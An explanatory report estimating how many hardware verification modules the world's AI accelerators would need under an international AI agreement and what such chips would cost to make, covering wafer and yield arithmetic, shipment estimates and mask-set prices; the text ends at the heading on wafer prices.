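# Production volume and cost of making verification modules for the world's AI accelerators

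## What a verification module is and how the cost of a chip is worked out

An AI accelerator is a processor for training and running AI models, such as an Nvidia GPU, a Google TPU or a Huawei Ascend. A verification module is a device, attached to an accelerator, a server or a network link, that gives other states evidence of how the owner uses the hardware. Nobody makes one in volume yet. Several research groups have proposed designs so that governments could check one another's compliance with a future agreement on AI. Most of the designs depend on a small chip that rival states would all have to trust. The price of that chip depends mostly on its size, how old a manufacturing process it can use, and how many chips the agreement requires.

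Verification modules are meant to address an old problem in arms control. A state that holds back its own AI development while its rival secretly carries on gives up an advantage and gets nothing in return, so neither side has much reason to accept a limit it cannot check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways of checking, which range from security features inside the accelerators to interviews with staff. Two of the six use external devices: taps that read network traffic, and sensors that record things like power draw. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would let AI chips keep running as long as supervisors can verify that the work is permitted. Otherwise the chips would be turned off, and someone would check that they stay off.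 *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found on-chip and off-chip verification mechanisms in only four of them.

Baker and colleagues' main objection to relying on the security features already in accelerators is that the inspecting state may not trust the companies that designed and made the chips, especially if the two states are the United States and China. The track record of such features is also mixed at best, since lone researchers on small budgets have broken those of leading companies. A flaw in the silicon usually stays there for the life of the chip, and replacing 4 million Nvidia H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A separate module avoids that expense. Technicians could add some versions to accelerators that are already running, and designers can keep the module simple because it does not have to be good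 at AI.

Both states then have reason to distrust the smaller chip. The inspecting state worries that a chip from its rival's factory contains a hidden switch that makes it report compliance whether or not the rival complies, while the inspected state worries that a chip from the other side will copy its secrets or shut down its data centre on command. Inspectors can take a random sample of finished chips, strip them layer by layer, scan each layer under an electron microscope and compare the result with the agreed design. Larger circuits are easier to scan, which is a reason besides price to use an old manufacturing process. But *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Ilhan and colleagues from the same year, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.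 Such an adversary might swap the chip inside its casing, or alter the chemistry of a few transistors without changing the wiring. So it matters who controls the factory, and that affects the cost as much as the chip's design does.

### What the silicon has to do

The least demanding design is a security chip, which holds a private cryptographic key and uses it to sign records. Anyone with the matching public key can check which chip signed a record and that nobody has altered it since. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes using a second processor beside an existing accelerator to prove roughly where in the world the accelerator is. The processor would exchange messages with servers in various places, whose operators would time the replies. The key must stay secret, because someone who extracts it can fake the location.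 The messages are short, and the chip can be slow. Many personal computers already contain a chip of this general kind.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, need much more. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) sets out the first full design. The design puts the accelerator and a secure processor inside a protective enclosure, and everything that enters or leaves the accelerator passes through the processor. The processor can read instructions and data, encrypt what goes out, count the computation used for a given AI model, and block work that breaks the rules. If someone breaks into the enclosure, sensors trigger a mechanism that wipes the secrets and permanently disables the accelerator.

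Petrie and Aarne (2025) call the chip a guarantee processor in *Part II* of a later series on the same idea. They relax one requirement, arguing that for verification alone the enclosure only has to be tamper-evident, meaning that an inspector can see afterwards that someone has opened it. They think the best place for a third party to put the processor is the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the cluster, because a data centre can swap that card for another maker's. Their specification includes a secure start-up that rejects unauthorised or outdated firmware, hardware for public-key cryptography, a random number generator, protection against voltage attacks and enough memory for months of logs. The network-card version needs encryption hardware as well, ideally running at 800 gigabits a second. The processor should also be able to redo the work of one of the 192 computing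 blocks in an Nvidia Blackwell accelerator, so that it can spot-check the accelerator's results, though they allow that less might be workable. Scher and Thiergart thought that developers could design and test one version of FlexHEG in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

A network tap reads the traffic on an accelerator's links without altering the accelerator. In the scheme Baker and colleagues sketch, taps log a random sample of the traffic, and trusted computers later compare the sample with the work the owner declared. Researchers have not yet solved the problem of how to make that comparison.

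The speed a tap must handle depends on where it is placed. Baker and colleagues put traffic between an accelerator and its memory or neighbouring accelerators at terabytes a second, and traffic between servers at around 100 gigabytes a second. For an H100, Petrie and Aarne give about 3 terabytes a second to memory, 900 gigabytes a second over NVLink (Nvidia's connection between accelerators) and 128 gigabytes a second over PCIe, the connection that leads to the wider network. The faster links are partly proprietary, and the memory shares a package with the accelerator, so tapping them would mean modifying some of the most advanced hardware in the data centre. Even between servers, a tap that kept everything would fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds.

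A chip that handles data faster needs more circuitry, because it has to process more data in each tick of its clock. At 100 gigabytes a second, a chip with 500 million ticks a second receives 1,600 bits per tick. The standard encryption method, AES, works on blocks of 128 bits. If one encryption engine can take in one block per tick, the chip needs 13 engines side by side. At the 3 terabytes a second of an accelerator's memory, it needs 375. The designer can add more engines, which makes the chip larger, or move to a newer manufacturing process, whose transistors are smaller and switch faster. A fast design generally does both. Petrie and Aarne also find that the work of encryption grows with the data rate. At roughly 75 operations per byte, encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take about 3% of its computing power, and encrypting all its memory traffic would take about 11%.

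Cankaya and colleagues instead put the tap as far out as possible, on the link between the data centre and the outside world. They want it to suit sites with 100,000 accelerators or more, where several devices could split the links between them. Their design needs no processor that both sides must trust. Passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre, let each side watch what the other side's equipment sends. They expect a demonstration device to cost about a few months' pay for a small team of engineers, plus a comparatively small sum for parts. If this design holds up against determined attackers, it considerably weakens the case for a custom chip. However, its aim is narrower, because it makes the results of undeclared work hard to smuggle out but does not directly prevent the work, and it does even that only if physical monitoring rules out hidden connections. They see taps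 between servers as a further layer of defence, and the fast silicon would go in those taps.

Published die sizes and unit prices for the module's own chip are hard to find. Petrie and colleagues thought the secure processor would probably be cheap relative to the accelerator, but gave no figure. Their prototype was to cost under $5,000 a unit, but most of that was for the AI processor inside, so its cost is a poor guide to the price of a security component. Petrie and Aarne estimate 10 to 40 person-years to design the guarantee processor and $10 million to $100 million for a full development programme. They also guess that data centre owners would tolerate a cost increase of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulation requires it and 20% with high-level political backing. For a $30,000 accelerator, those increases are $300–600, $1,500 and $6,000, which must also cover the enclosure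 and installation.

The only concrete figure on size comes from *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), which reviews a design that spreads small security blocks across the accelerator itself. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, and 10,000 blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100. Because these blocks are part of the accelerator, the figure doesn't give the size of a separate chip, but it suggests that the security logic is small and that moving and inspecting data is what would make a module's chip large. Ansari adds that the published literature has not yet addressed how much performance is lost when all of an accelerator's traffic goes through a guarantee processor.

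### From wafer to working chip

Chipmakers build chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon that measure 300 mm across in most modern factories. Machines print the same rectangular pattern many times across the wafer, in layers, and a saw then cuts the rectangles apart into individual dies. Some dies fail because a stray particle or a printing error has ruined a circuit, and the share that work is called the yield. The stencils used for printing are called masks, and a mask set is all the masks for one design. Each set fits one design in one factory, so a customer who changes the design or takes it to a different foundry (a company that makes chips to other companies' designs) generally pays for new masks.

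A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, named in nanometres. The 65 nm node dates from the mid-2000s and 28 nm from around 2011; current accelerators use nodes with names like 4 nm and 3 nm. The names no longer match any real dimension on the chip, but a larger number still means an older node, with bigger transistors and cheaper masks and wafers.

The cost of one finished chip is then:

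**unit cost = (design + masks + certification) ÷ number of chips + wafer price ÷ good dies per wafer + packaging and test**

Certification means paying an independent laboratory to confirm that the chip meets a security standard. Packaging puts the bare die into a casing with electrical contacts. The bracket contains the one-off costs, which are the same for one chip or a hundred million. They are divided by the number of chips made from the design over its whole life, not in one year. Each $10 million of one-off cost adds $10,000 per chip in a run of a thousand, $100 in a run of a hundred thousand, and $1 in a run of ten million. The wafer term barely changes with volume, apart from any discount a large customer can negotiate.

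To get the number of good dies, start with how many fit on the wafer. A common approximation, for a wafer of diameter d and a die of area S, is:

**dies per wafer = πd²/4S − πd/√(2S)**

The first part of the formula is the area of the wafer divided by the area of the die. Because rectangular dies can't completely fill a circular wafer, the second part subtracts the incomplete dies around the rim. It is the circumference of the wafer divided by the diagonal of a square die.

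The calculation can be illustrated with two hypothetical chips, neither of which is specified in any proposal. The small security chip measures 25 square millimetres at 65 nm. It signs records and holds keys but does not inspect fast data traffic. The link-speed chip measures 100 square millimetres at 28 nm and reads data as it passes between servers. For the small chip on a 300 mm wafer, the first part of the formula is 2,827 and the second is 133, which leaves about 2,690 dies. For the link-speed chip, it is 707 minus 67, or 640 dies. The table uses an assumed yield of 90% for both.

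| | Small security chip | Link-speed chip |
|---|---|---|
| Process node | 65 nm | 28 nm |
| Die area | 25 mm² | 100 mm² |
| Dies per 300 mm wafer | about 2,690 | about 640 |
| Good dies at 90% yield | about 2,420 | about 576 |
| Silicon cost per chip for each $1,000 of wafer price | $0.41 | $1.74 |

Even if a wafer cost several thousand dollars, the silicon in either chip would cost only a few dollars, or perhaps the low tens of dollars, compared with $30,000 for an accelerator. If verification modules turn out to be expensive, the cost of the wafer is unlikely to be the reason.

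These counts are slightly high because the formula ignores the material lost to the saw between dies. Allowing 0.1 mm for each cut would lower them to about 2,590 and 627 before yield. The yield assumption matters more, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects land at random and both nodes have equally many per square centimetre, a die four times as large has the small die's yield raised to the fourth power, which is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The link-speed chip would then give 420 good dies per wafer instead of 576, and its silicon cost would rise by 37%. Both nodes are mature, so 90% for each is a reasonable assumption.

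Petrie and colleagues suggest guarding against a backdoor in any single chip by putting three secure processors from different manufacturers in each device and letting two outvote the third. This would multiply the total cost, because ten million modules would need thirty million chips and probably three sets of one-off costs.

Nvidia's large graphics chips offer a rough check on whether the two sizes are plausible. They packed about 2.4 million transistors into a square millimetre at 65 nm and about 13 million at 28 nm. The small chip would therefore hold some 60 million transistors, which looks ample for keys and signatures. It is less clear whether the link-speed chip is big enough. A Blackwell accelerator has 208 billion transistors, so one of its 192 computing blocks corresponds to about 1.1 billion, which would cover around 80 square millimetres at 28 nm and around 450 at 65 nm. This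 estimate is crude, since much of an accelerator is memory and wiring that a guarantee processor might not need, and since circuits at 28 nm also run slower. But it suggests that 100 square millimetres would be a tight fit for everything on Petrie and Aarne's list and a more comfortable one for a plain tap.

A tap on the fastest links might need a 16 nm or newer process, regardless of its area. Network cards that run at 800 gigabits a second usually split the data over eight lanes of 100 gigabits, and chipmakers have mostly built the transceivers for such lanes at 16 nm and below. The 28 nm chip suits slower connections, such as the 100-gigabit links that Cankaya and colleagues treat as typical at the edge of a data centre. Moving to 16 nm would shrink the die but raise the price of the masks and each wafer.

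## How many modules the world's AI accelerators would need

If every accelerator gets its own module, the number of modules needed depends on how many accelerators exist and how many more manufacturers make each year. They rarely publish either figure. The most complete public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Its *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators by the fourth quarter of 2025, about half of them Nvidia's.

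Most of these accelerators are recent. In a quarterly table that Epoch AI generated in January 2026, the rows add up to 3.2 million for 2022 and 2023 together, 8.5 million for 2024, and 7.7 million for the first three quarters of 2025. The table includes another 1.4 million for the fourth quarter of 2025, but the data for that quarter are incomplete.

### How good the count is

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a different way of estimating the number of accelerators for each maker. Nvidia reports its revenue from data-centre processors every quarter, so Epoch splits that revenue between chip types and divides by an estimated price for each. Figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provide a check on the result. He said that by October 2025 the company had sold 4 million chips of its Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and 6 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding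 China. The Blackwell figure counts dies, and each package holds two, so it represents 3 million accelerators. A module programme based on the 6 million figure would order twice as many Blackwell modules as necessary. Epoch's model gives 4.3 million Hopper and 2.5 million Blackwell accelerators, and the total is within a few per cent of Huang's.

For Google's TPUs, Epoch starts with the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them, estimates how much of it comes from Google, and divides that by a price calculated from manufacturing costs and an assumed profit margin. For Huawei, Epoch relies on outside estimates, which for 2025 range from 200,000 chips (the US Commerce Department) to about 800,000 (the research firm SemiAnalysis). Epoch uses the higher figure.

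Amazon's numbers were the least reliable. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in March 2026 Epoch cut its estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 chip from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million because Amazon had disclosed a figure. The January table predates this correction, and subtracting 1.1 million leaves 19.6 million accelerators. The table also covers only about a month of the fourth quarter for Nvidia and Google, and the missing weeks would add perhaps 1.3 million at the third quarter's rate. About 21 million accelerators had therefore probably shipped by the end of 2025.

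Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90% intervals for individual chip models and quarters, and these mostly span a factor of two, or about 1.5 times in either direction. Errors for different makers should partly cancel in the total, though the Amazon correction alone changed the total by 5%.

Epoch leaves out several makers, including Microsoft, Intel and some start-ups, and thinks their chips together provide less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. Those chips could need a larger share of the modules. Meta, for example, said in March 2026 that it had deployed hundreds of thousands of its own chips. Most are probably old models with a small fraction of an H100's power, but each would need a module if the agreement made no exceptions. Epoch also leaves out gaming graphics cards, some of which can do useful AI work, and doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired.

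### Units and computing power

Most published statements about the growth of AI hardware are about computing power, which Epoch measures in H100-equivalents (the number of H100s that could do as many 8-bit operations a second). These statements are a poor guide to how many verification modules the world would need, because that depends on the number of accelerators, not on how powerful they are. The January table allows a direct comparison of the two measures.

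| | Units, Q3 2024 | Units, Q3 2025 | H100-equivalents, Q3 2024 | H100-equivalents, Q3 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1,066,000 | 1,032,000 | 832,000 | 2,373,000 |
| Google | 559,000 | 781,000 | 183,000 | 796,000 |
| Amazon (before correction) | 375,000 | 575,000 | 132,000 | 388,000 |
| Huawei | 113,000 | 200,000 | 45,000 | 132,000 |
| AMD | 142,000 | 114,000 | 169,000 | 203,000 |
| Total | 2,254,000 | 2,702,000 | 1,361,000 | 3,892,000 |

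Nvidia shipped slightly fewer accelerators than a year earlier, but with nearly three times the computing power. Across all five makers, units rose by 20% over the year. From the first quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, units rose by 55%, or 34% a year, and computing power rose by a factor of 4.2, or 160% a year.

If Amazon's corrected Trainium2 shipments are spread evenly within each period, unit growth over those six quarters drops from 55% to about 45%. But Epoch is unsure whether Amazon shipped 200,000 or a million of its older chips in 2024, and the low figure would raise growth to around 64%. A fair estimate of annual growth is about 30%.

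Google's results for 2026 fit the pattern. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that TPU shipments rose by about 65% in one quarter, to roughly 800,000 in Broadcom's third fiscal quarter, which ended in early August. The January table lists 691,000 for Google in the second calendar quarter of 2025 and 781,000 in the third, so units grew by between 2% and 16% over a full year. The computing power in them grew about two and a half to three times, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

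Unit counts for the whole market in 2026 are harder to find, especially for Nvidia, but figures for individual companies allow a rough estimate. Two quarters of about 485,000 and 800,000 TPUs suggest perhaps 3 million for the year, less than the 3.7 million that the bank UBS forecast, according to MEXC's *The AI Chip War Heats Up* (2026). Huawei expects to ship around 1.5 million, according to a Wall Street Journal article excerpted in Chip Briefing's newsletter, *Weekly*. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, has a target of 500,000. Nvidia, Amazon and AMD would together ship 5.9 million at their pace in the third quarter of 2025, or 7.7 million with 30% growth. The total is between 11 and 13 million, which would bring cumulative shipments to 32–34 million by the end of 2026.

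### Will there be 200 million by 2028?

In July 2026, the New York Times projected that the world was on pace for about 200 million AI chips by the end of 2028, in another article excerpted by Chip Briefing. The article started from 20 million chips and doubled the number roughly every nine months. The 29 months from July 2026 to the end of 2028 allow 3.2 doublings, which gives about 190 million chips. If this projection were right, any module programme would have to be several times larger than the shipment data suggest.

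The nine-month doubling time appears to come from Epoch, where it describes the computing power that makers add each quarter, not the number of accelerators. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that this added computing power has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The two measures are easy to confuse because in late 2025 the world had roughly 20 million accelerators and also roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. The projection is reasonable, and may even be low, as a number of H100-equivalents, but it is almost certainly much too high as a count of accelerators that each need a module.

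Electricity demand provides a separate check on the number of accelerators. Epoch AI estimates that an accelerator draws around 1,000 watts at full load. A data centre needs roughly twice the power its accelerators draw, so adding 180 million accelerators would take about 360 gigawatts, around three-quarters of average US electricity consumption. In late 2025, the world's AI data centres had a total capacity in the tens of gigawatts.

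The number of accelerators shipped in 2028 will depend mainly on how fast computing power per accelerator grows. The average nearly doubled each year in 2024 and 2025, as Blackwell replaced Hopper, and that met most of the growth in demand. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found a slower rate over a longer period. In the leading AI supercomputers, performance per chip and the number of chips each grew by a factor of 1.6 a year. If performance per chip returns to that pace while total computing power keeps growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, the number of accelerators will have to grow by about 56% a year.

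The three cases in the table below all start from 10 million accelerators a year, close to the rate in late 2025, and 21 million already shipped. In the low case, the number shipped each year stays flat because all growth in computing power comes from more powerful chips, as happened at Nvidia between 2024 and 2025. The central case continues the recent growth in units, and the high case uses the growth rate from the supercomputer study. The wafer counts assume one chip per accelerator and use the 90% yield and die sizes of the two illustrative chips.

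| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in units per year | 0% | 30% | 60% |
| Accelerators shipped in 2028 | 10 million | 22 million | 41 million |
| Total shipped by end of 2028 | 51 million | 73 million | 104 million |
| Wafers in 2028, small security chip | 4,100 | 9,100 | 16,900 |
| Wafers in 2028, link-speed chip | 17,400 | 38,200 | 71,200 |

Even the high case ends at about half of 200 million, and it would need about 80 gigawatts of new capacity in 2028 alone. Rallies' *DRAM Demand to Surge 27%, TPU Shipments May Exceed 35M Units*, an item on an investment site, goes further and forecasts that shipments of Google's TPUs will grow from about 4.3 million in 2026 to over 35 million in 2028. That would require about 70 gigawatts for one family of chips. The forecast may count something other than finished packages, as Huang's Blackwell figure did, and it is hard to reconcile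 with what Broadcom, the supplier, reports. Millward's (2026) *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told investors in September 2026 that the company could ship significantly more, but worried about whether customers could install the chips on time.

An agreement might also slow AI development. Owners would then buy fewer accelerators, and the low case, or an even lower one, would be the one to plan for.

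### Where the module attaches

The count so far is based on one module per accelerator. Far fewer would be needed with one per server or rack, since H100s usually sit in servers of eight and most of Nvidia's Blackwell chips go into racks of 72.

| One module for each | New accelerators (10 million a year) | Accelerators already shipped (20 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | 10 million | 20 million |
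| Server of 8 | 1.25 million | 2.5 million |
| Rack of 72 | 139,000 | 278,000 |
| Group of 4,000, at the data centre's edge | 2,500 | 5,000 |

The server and rack rows are calculated as if every accelerator came in that arrangement. Real fleets are mixed, so a programme would need several versions of the module.

Using fewer modules saves on silicon, packaging and installation, but it doesn't change the one-off cost per accelerator. A $10 million design bill works out to $1 per module with one module per accelerator and $72 per module with one per rack, or $1 per accelerator in both cases.

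Using fewer modules leaves more traffic unmonitored. A module on a rack of 72 can monitor what enters and leaves the rack, but the accelerators inside exchange most of their data over Nvidia's own links, which bypass the module. A rack of B200s has the computing power of about 180 H100s, so an operator could run a fairly large job inside one rack without any of its internal traffic crossing a monitored link. This matters less for a module that only signs records of location or identity, provided inspectors can tell whether someone has swapped the accelerators behind it.

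Counting by server instead of by accelerator doesn't much reduce the number of modules needed to tap network links. An H100 server typically has one high-speed network card for each of its eight accelerators, so putting the chip on the card, as Petrie and Aarne prefer, would still take about one module per accelerator. The link-speed chip is the natural choice for these taps, so the more expensive of the two illustrative chips is also the one whose numbers are harder to reduce.

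### The gateway at the edge of the data centre

The last row of the table roughly matches the gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose, which taps a data centre's outside connection and needs no jointly trusted processor. They would build it from off-the-shelf parts, such as network cards, optical components and FPGAs (chips that a customer can reconfigure after purchase).

When a user's request arrives at a data centre, a front-end server removes the encryption that protected it on the internet, and the data packet enters the gateway. The gateway first overwrites the parts of the packet's header where someone could hide a message, such as port numbers and padding. The new values have to be unpredictable for security reasons, but if either state chose them, it could use them to send signals. So each state's equipment commits to a random number before seeing the other's, and the gateway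 combines the two. The gateway also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets could carry a message too. Then it computes a hash of the contents, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes, and sends only the hash to the inspecting state. It processes outgoing replies the same way.

The operator must store the full data. Inspectors later pick hashes at random, and the operator must show, inside a secure facility, that its declared work produces data with those hashes. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks will catch at least one false record 96% of the time. This probability doesn't depend on the total number of records, so the scheme suits very large sites.

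The paper's figures also allow an estimate of how many gateways a site needs. A site with 200,000 accelerators, each producing 2,000 tokens (fragments of words) a second, would send 80 gigabytes a second if every token went out in its own packet of about 200 bytes. That traffic would need seven links of 100 gigabits a second each. At that rate, 10 million accelerators would need only about 350 monitored links. Cankaya and colleagues expect operators to spread the work over more devices, perhaps one for each group of several thousand accelerators, and the table assumes one for every 4,000. Operators would also want a second device on each link, since a broken gateway would cut off everything behind it.

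A custom chip cannot be justified on cost at a few thousand devices a year. Spreading a $10 million design cost over 2,500 gateways would add $4,000 to each. That is trivial compared with the cost of the accelerators behind each gateway, but buyers can avoid it by using parts already on the market.

The gateway has several blind spots, some of them large. It can't detect computation whose results stay inside the building, so a secret training run could continue for months undetected. It also can't yet fully stop an operator from smuggling results out. AI systems don't always give exactly the same output when they repeat the same work, so inspectors have to tolerate small deviations, and an operator can hide data in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this leak at about 0.1 bits per token. For the site of 200,000 accelerators, that adds up to 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a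 one-terabyte model in under three days. They regard this as a worst case, in which the site runs at full capacity and the cheat controls every output. They think software that gives exactly repeatable results could reduce the leak to nearly zero, and some developers have already released such software.

Messages going *into* the data centre are another gap, because users can type anything and the gateway doesn't rewrite it. Radio signals, signals on power lines and any cable the inspectors have missed are also gaps. Nobody has yet tested the whole device. The team's software simulation ran at 39 megabits a second, about 2,500 times slower than one of the links the device would have to handle, though other groups have built versions of the main components that run at full speed.

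A few thousand gateways might be enough to verify an agreement that mostly restricts what companies offer to the public, but verifying limits on training requires millions of taps or modules inside data centers to monitor activity between accelerators.

### Retrofits, exemptions and spares

Fitting modules to accelerators already in service is a large, one-off job. If an agreement gave owners two years to fit 20 million modules, demand in those years would be double the demand from new accelerators alone. The 20 million figure matches the number of accelerators shipped by late 2025. It already looks low with 32–34 million shipped by the end of 2026, unless retirements and exemptions reduce the number that need modules.

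Retirements will somewhat reduce the number of modules needed. Epoch AI assumes that an Nvidia accelerator typically lasts three to six years, so many of the 3.2 million sold in 2022 and 2023 will be out of use before any agreement takes effect. Inspectors would still want proof that the owners had destroyed these accelerators and not resold them.

Exempting weak chips would save more. Accelerators with less than a fifth of an H100's computing power make up about a quarter of the units in the January table, or 5.2 million, but only 5% of the computing power. The largest group is Google's TPU v5e, with 2.4 million. Another 1.5 million are Nvidia H20s, which would be odd to exempt because they are good at running finished AI models. Nvidia made them for the Chinese market with little raw computing power but plenty of fast memory. Without the H20s, the exemption would cover 3.7 million chips,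 which account for 18% of the modules and 4% of the computing power. That count includes a million old Amazon chips, of which there may be far fewer.

That 4% still comes to 700,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 1, the world's largest AI data centre in February 2025, had 200,000 by Epoch AI's estimate. The exempt chips would be fairly harmless if they were scattered over many old installations, but a state that gathered them in one place would have a large data centre with no modules in it. A sensible rule would probably exempt weak chips only below a certain number per site, or cover them with one module per server.

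A university with a dozen accelerators poses little risk, and inspecting it would take as much travel as inspecting a larger site. But public data don't show how many accelerators are in small sites, so it's uncertain how many modules exempting them would save. The dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* captured only 10–20% of AI supercomputer capacity. Many accelerators are clearly now concentrated in very large sites. By late December 2025, Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, held an estimated 714,000 Trainium2 chips. Equipping them would take 7% of a year's output of 10 million modules.

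The retrofit would fall mostly on the United States, which has received 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI. About 10% has gone to China, including what China makes itself. China's share of the *modules* would be larger, because its chips are weaker than average. Huawei's and Cambricon's chips and the versions that Nvidia made for the Chinese market together come to about 3.1 million accelerators, or 15% of the total. Huawei's share of units in 2025 was roughly 6% by Epoch AI's count, and nearer 8% in the January table. These shares would affect how two rival factories might split the work.

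Smuggled chips are also a problem for a retrofit. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000, or about a third of China's computing power. Nobody can fit modules to accelerators whose owners deny having them, so the agreement would need some other way to find these chips.

Replacing failed modules adds a little to the total. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. From this, Cankaya and colleagues derive about one failure per 50,000 hours of accelerator use. If modules failed that often, 17% of them would fail every year. But an interruption doesn't necessarily mean a chip has failed, and a small chip made on an old process should be far more reliable than an H100 at full load. If we instead assume that 2% of modules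 need replacing each year, 30 million modules in service would require 600,000 replacements annually.

Inspectors will also destroy some chips to look inside them. As with the gateway's hashes, checking 3,200 random chips gives a 96% chance of finding tampering that affects one chip in a thousand, provided that inspectors recognise it when they see it. Repeating this for each of 100 batches a year would destroy 320,000 chips. Replacements and inspection together add roughly 10% to an annual demand of 10 million, which is well within the uncertainty about the demand itself.

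### The reference demand and what counts as affordable

A cautious reference demand for costing is 10 million modules a year for new accelerators, plus a one-time 20 million for those already shipped. The annual figure is about four times the corrected shipments for the third quarter of 2025 and equals the low case for 2028. Higher demand would raise the total cost but lower the cost per chip.

At 2,420 good dies per wafer, making 10 million small security chips a year takes about 4,100 wafers. At 576 per wafer, making 10 million link-speed chips a year takes about 17,400. The one-time 20 million chips add 8,300 wafers if they are small security chips or 34,700 if they are link-speed chips. These are small orders for the industry. Chinese factories alone made roughly 30,000 advanced wafers a month in 2025, according to the Wall Street Journal article that Chip Briefing excerpts. A year's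 supply of link-speed chips would equal about 18 days of that output, and a year's supply of small security chips about four days. This compares only scale, because the advanced wafers use newer processes than either illustrative chip.

The cheaper the accelerator, the harder it is to afford a module at a given price. Epoch AI's prices for the main chips on sale in the third quarter of 2025 run from about $4,000 for a Trainium2 to $43,000 for Nvidia's B300. A module that cost $100 in total would add 2.5% to the price of the Trainium2 and 0.2% to that of the B300. Petrie and Aarne thought owners would tolerate an increase of 1–2% ordinarily and 5% under regulation, which is $40–80 and $200 on a Trainium2, and $430–860 and $2,150 on a B300.

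The gap arises partly because Nvidia's prices include a large profit, while Amazon designs the Trainium2 itself, so $4,000 is close to what that chip costs to make. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B200, which sells for about $37,000, costs around $6,400 to produce. Both companies' figures leave out most of the server, the network and the building, which the owner also has to pay for.

Total spending is a steadier measure. Multiplying units by prices in the January table gives about $51 billion for the third quarter of 2025 ($50 billion after the Amazon correction), or about $200 billion a year. One per cent of that, $2 billion, would cover 10 million modules at $200 each. The New York Times reported that the market research firm IDC put the world's investment in AI infrastructure, including data centres and other equipment, at $318 billion in 2025 and expected it to pass $1 trillion by 2029.

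## One mask set at a commercial foundry

Most companies that design chips don't own a factory. They send a finished design to a foundry, pay for one mask set and buy wafers as they need them. Buying treaty chips this way would require no new factory or special production line, so it is the natural baseline against which to compare costlier arrangements. Its cost depends on the prices of the mask set and each wafer, which foundries treat as trade secrets.

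### Mask sets from 180 nm to 7 nm

Public cost figures come from chip suppliers, analysts and university courses, and few are recent. In 2016, Tekmos, a custom chip supplier, priced a mask set at $35,000 for 180 nm, $100,000 for 110 nm and $400,000 for 65 nm. SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor Design Renaissance* (2022) gives rough figures of hundreds of thousands of dollars between 90 and 45 nm, over $1 million at 28 nm and over $10 million at 7 nm. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025), which proposes chips with an AI model wired permanently into the silicon, gives the latest figure for 28 nm, $2–3 million.

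Direct prices for 130 nm and 16 nm are harder to find. A 130 nm set should cost perhaps $70,000, between Tekmos's prices for 180 and 110 nm. For 16 nm, a rough guide is the price list of Europractice, a European programme that gives universities and small companies access to foundries. Its discounted 2026 price for space on a shared wafer run is €16,700 per square millimetre at 28 nm and €33,000 at 12 nm. If mask prices rise in the same ratio, a 12 nm set costs about twice as much as a 28 nm set. The 16 nm node is similar to 12 nm, so its masks probably cost $2–6 million.

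A much older price for 65 nm appears in lecture slides by Baas (2007), which quote an *EE Times* interview with Naveed Sherwani, then head of the chip design company Open-Silicon.

| Node | Price of a mask set | Date of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 nm | $35,000 | 2016 | Tekmos |
| 130 nm | about $70,000 | 2016 | estimated from the prices at 180 and 110 nm |
| 65 nm | $1.5 million | 2007 | Baas |
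| 65 nm | $400,000 | 2016 | Tekmos |
| 65 nm | hundreds of thousands | 2022 | SemiAnalysis |
| 28 nm | over $1 million | 2022 | SemiAnalysis |
| 28 nm | $2–3 million | 2025 | *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* |
| 16 nm | $2–6 million | 2026 | estimated from the prices at 28 nm |
| 7 nm | over $10 million | 2022 | SemiAnalysis |

The prices for 65 nm differ almost fourfold, mostly because they date from different years. The node was new in early 2007, and nine years later the price had dropped by 73%. AnySilicon's *Semiconductor Wafer Mask Costs* describes the same pattern for every node, with masks extremely expensive when a process first appears and cheaper each year as production matures.

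Outdated prices also continue to be cited. Sherwani predicted in 2007, before any foundry sold 45 nm commercially, that a 45 nm mask set would cost $3 million, double the price at 65 nm. The same figure appears in Greaves's Cambridge course notes (2008), whose copyright runs to 2015. By 2022, SemiAnalysis put the price of a 45 nm set in the hundreds of thousands of dollars.

The spread at 28 nm is harder to explain by age, since the higher figure is newer. Some of the spread may reflect real differences in price, because the number of layers, and therefore masks, depends on the options the customer picks, and large customers negotiate. The higher figure is also a budget assumption in a research proposal, not a quote from a foundry.

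A reasonable central assumption is that a mask set costs $500,000 for the small security chip at 65 nm (range $400,000 to $1.5 million) and $2 million for the link-speed chip at 28 nm (range $1 million to $3 million). The top of the 65 nm range is almost certainly too high today.

### Wafer prices

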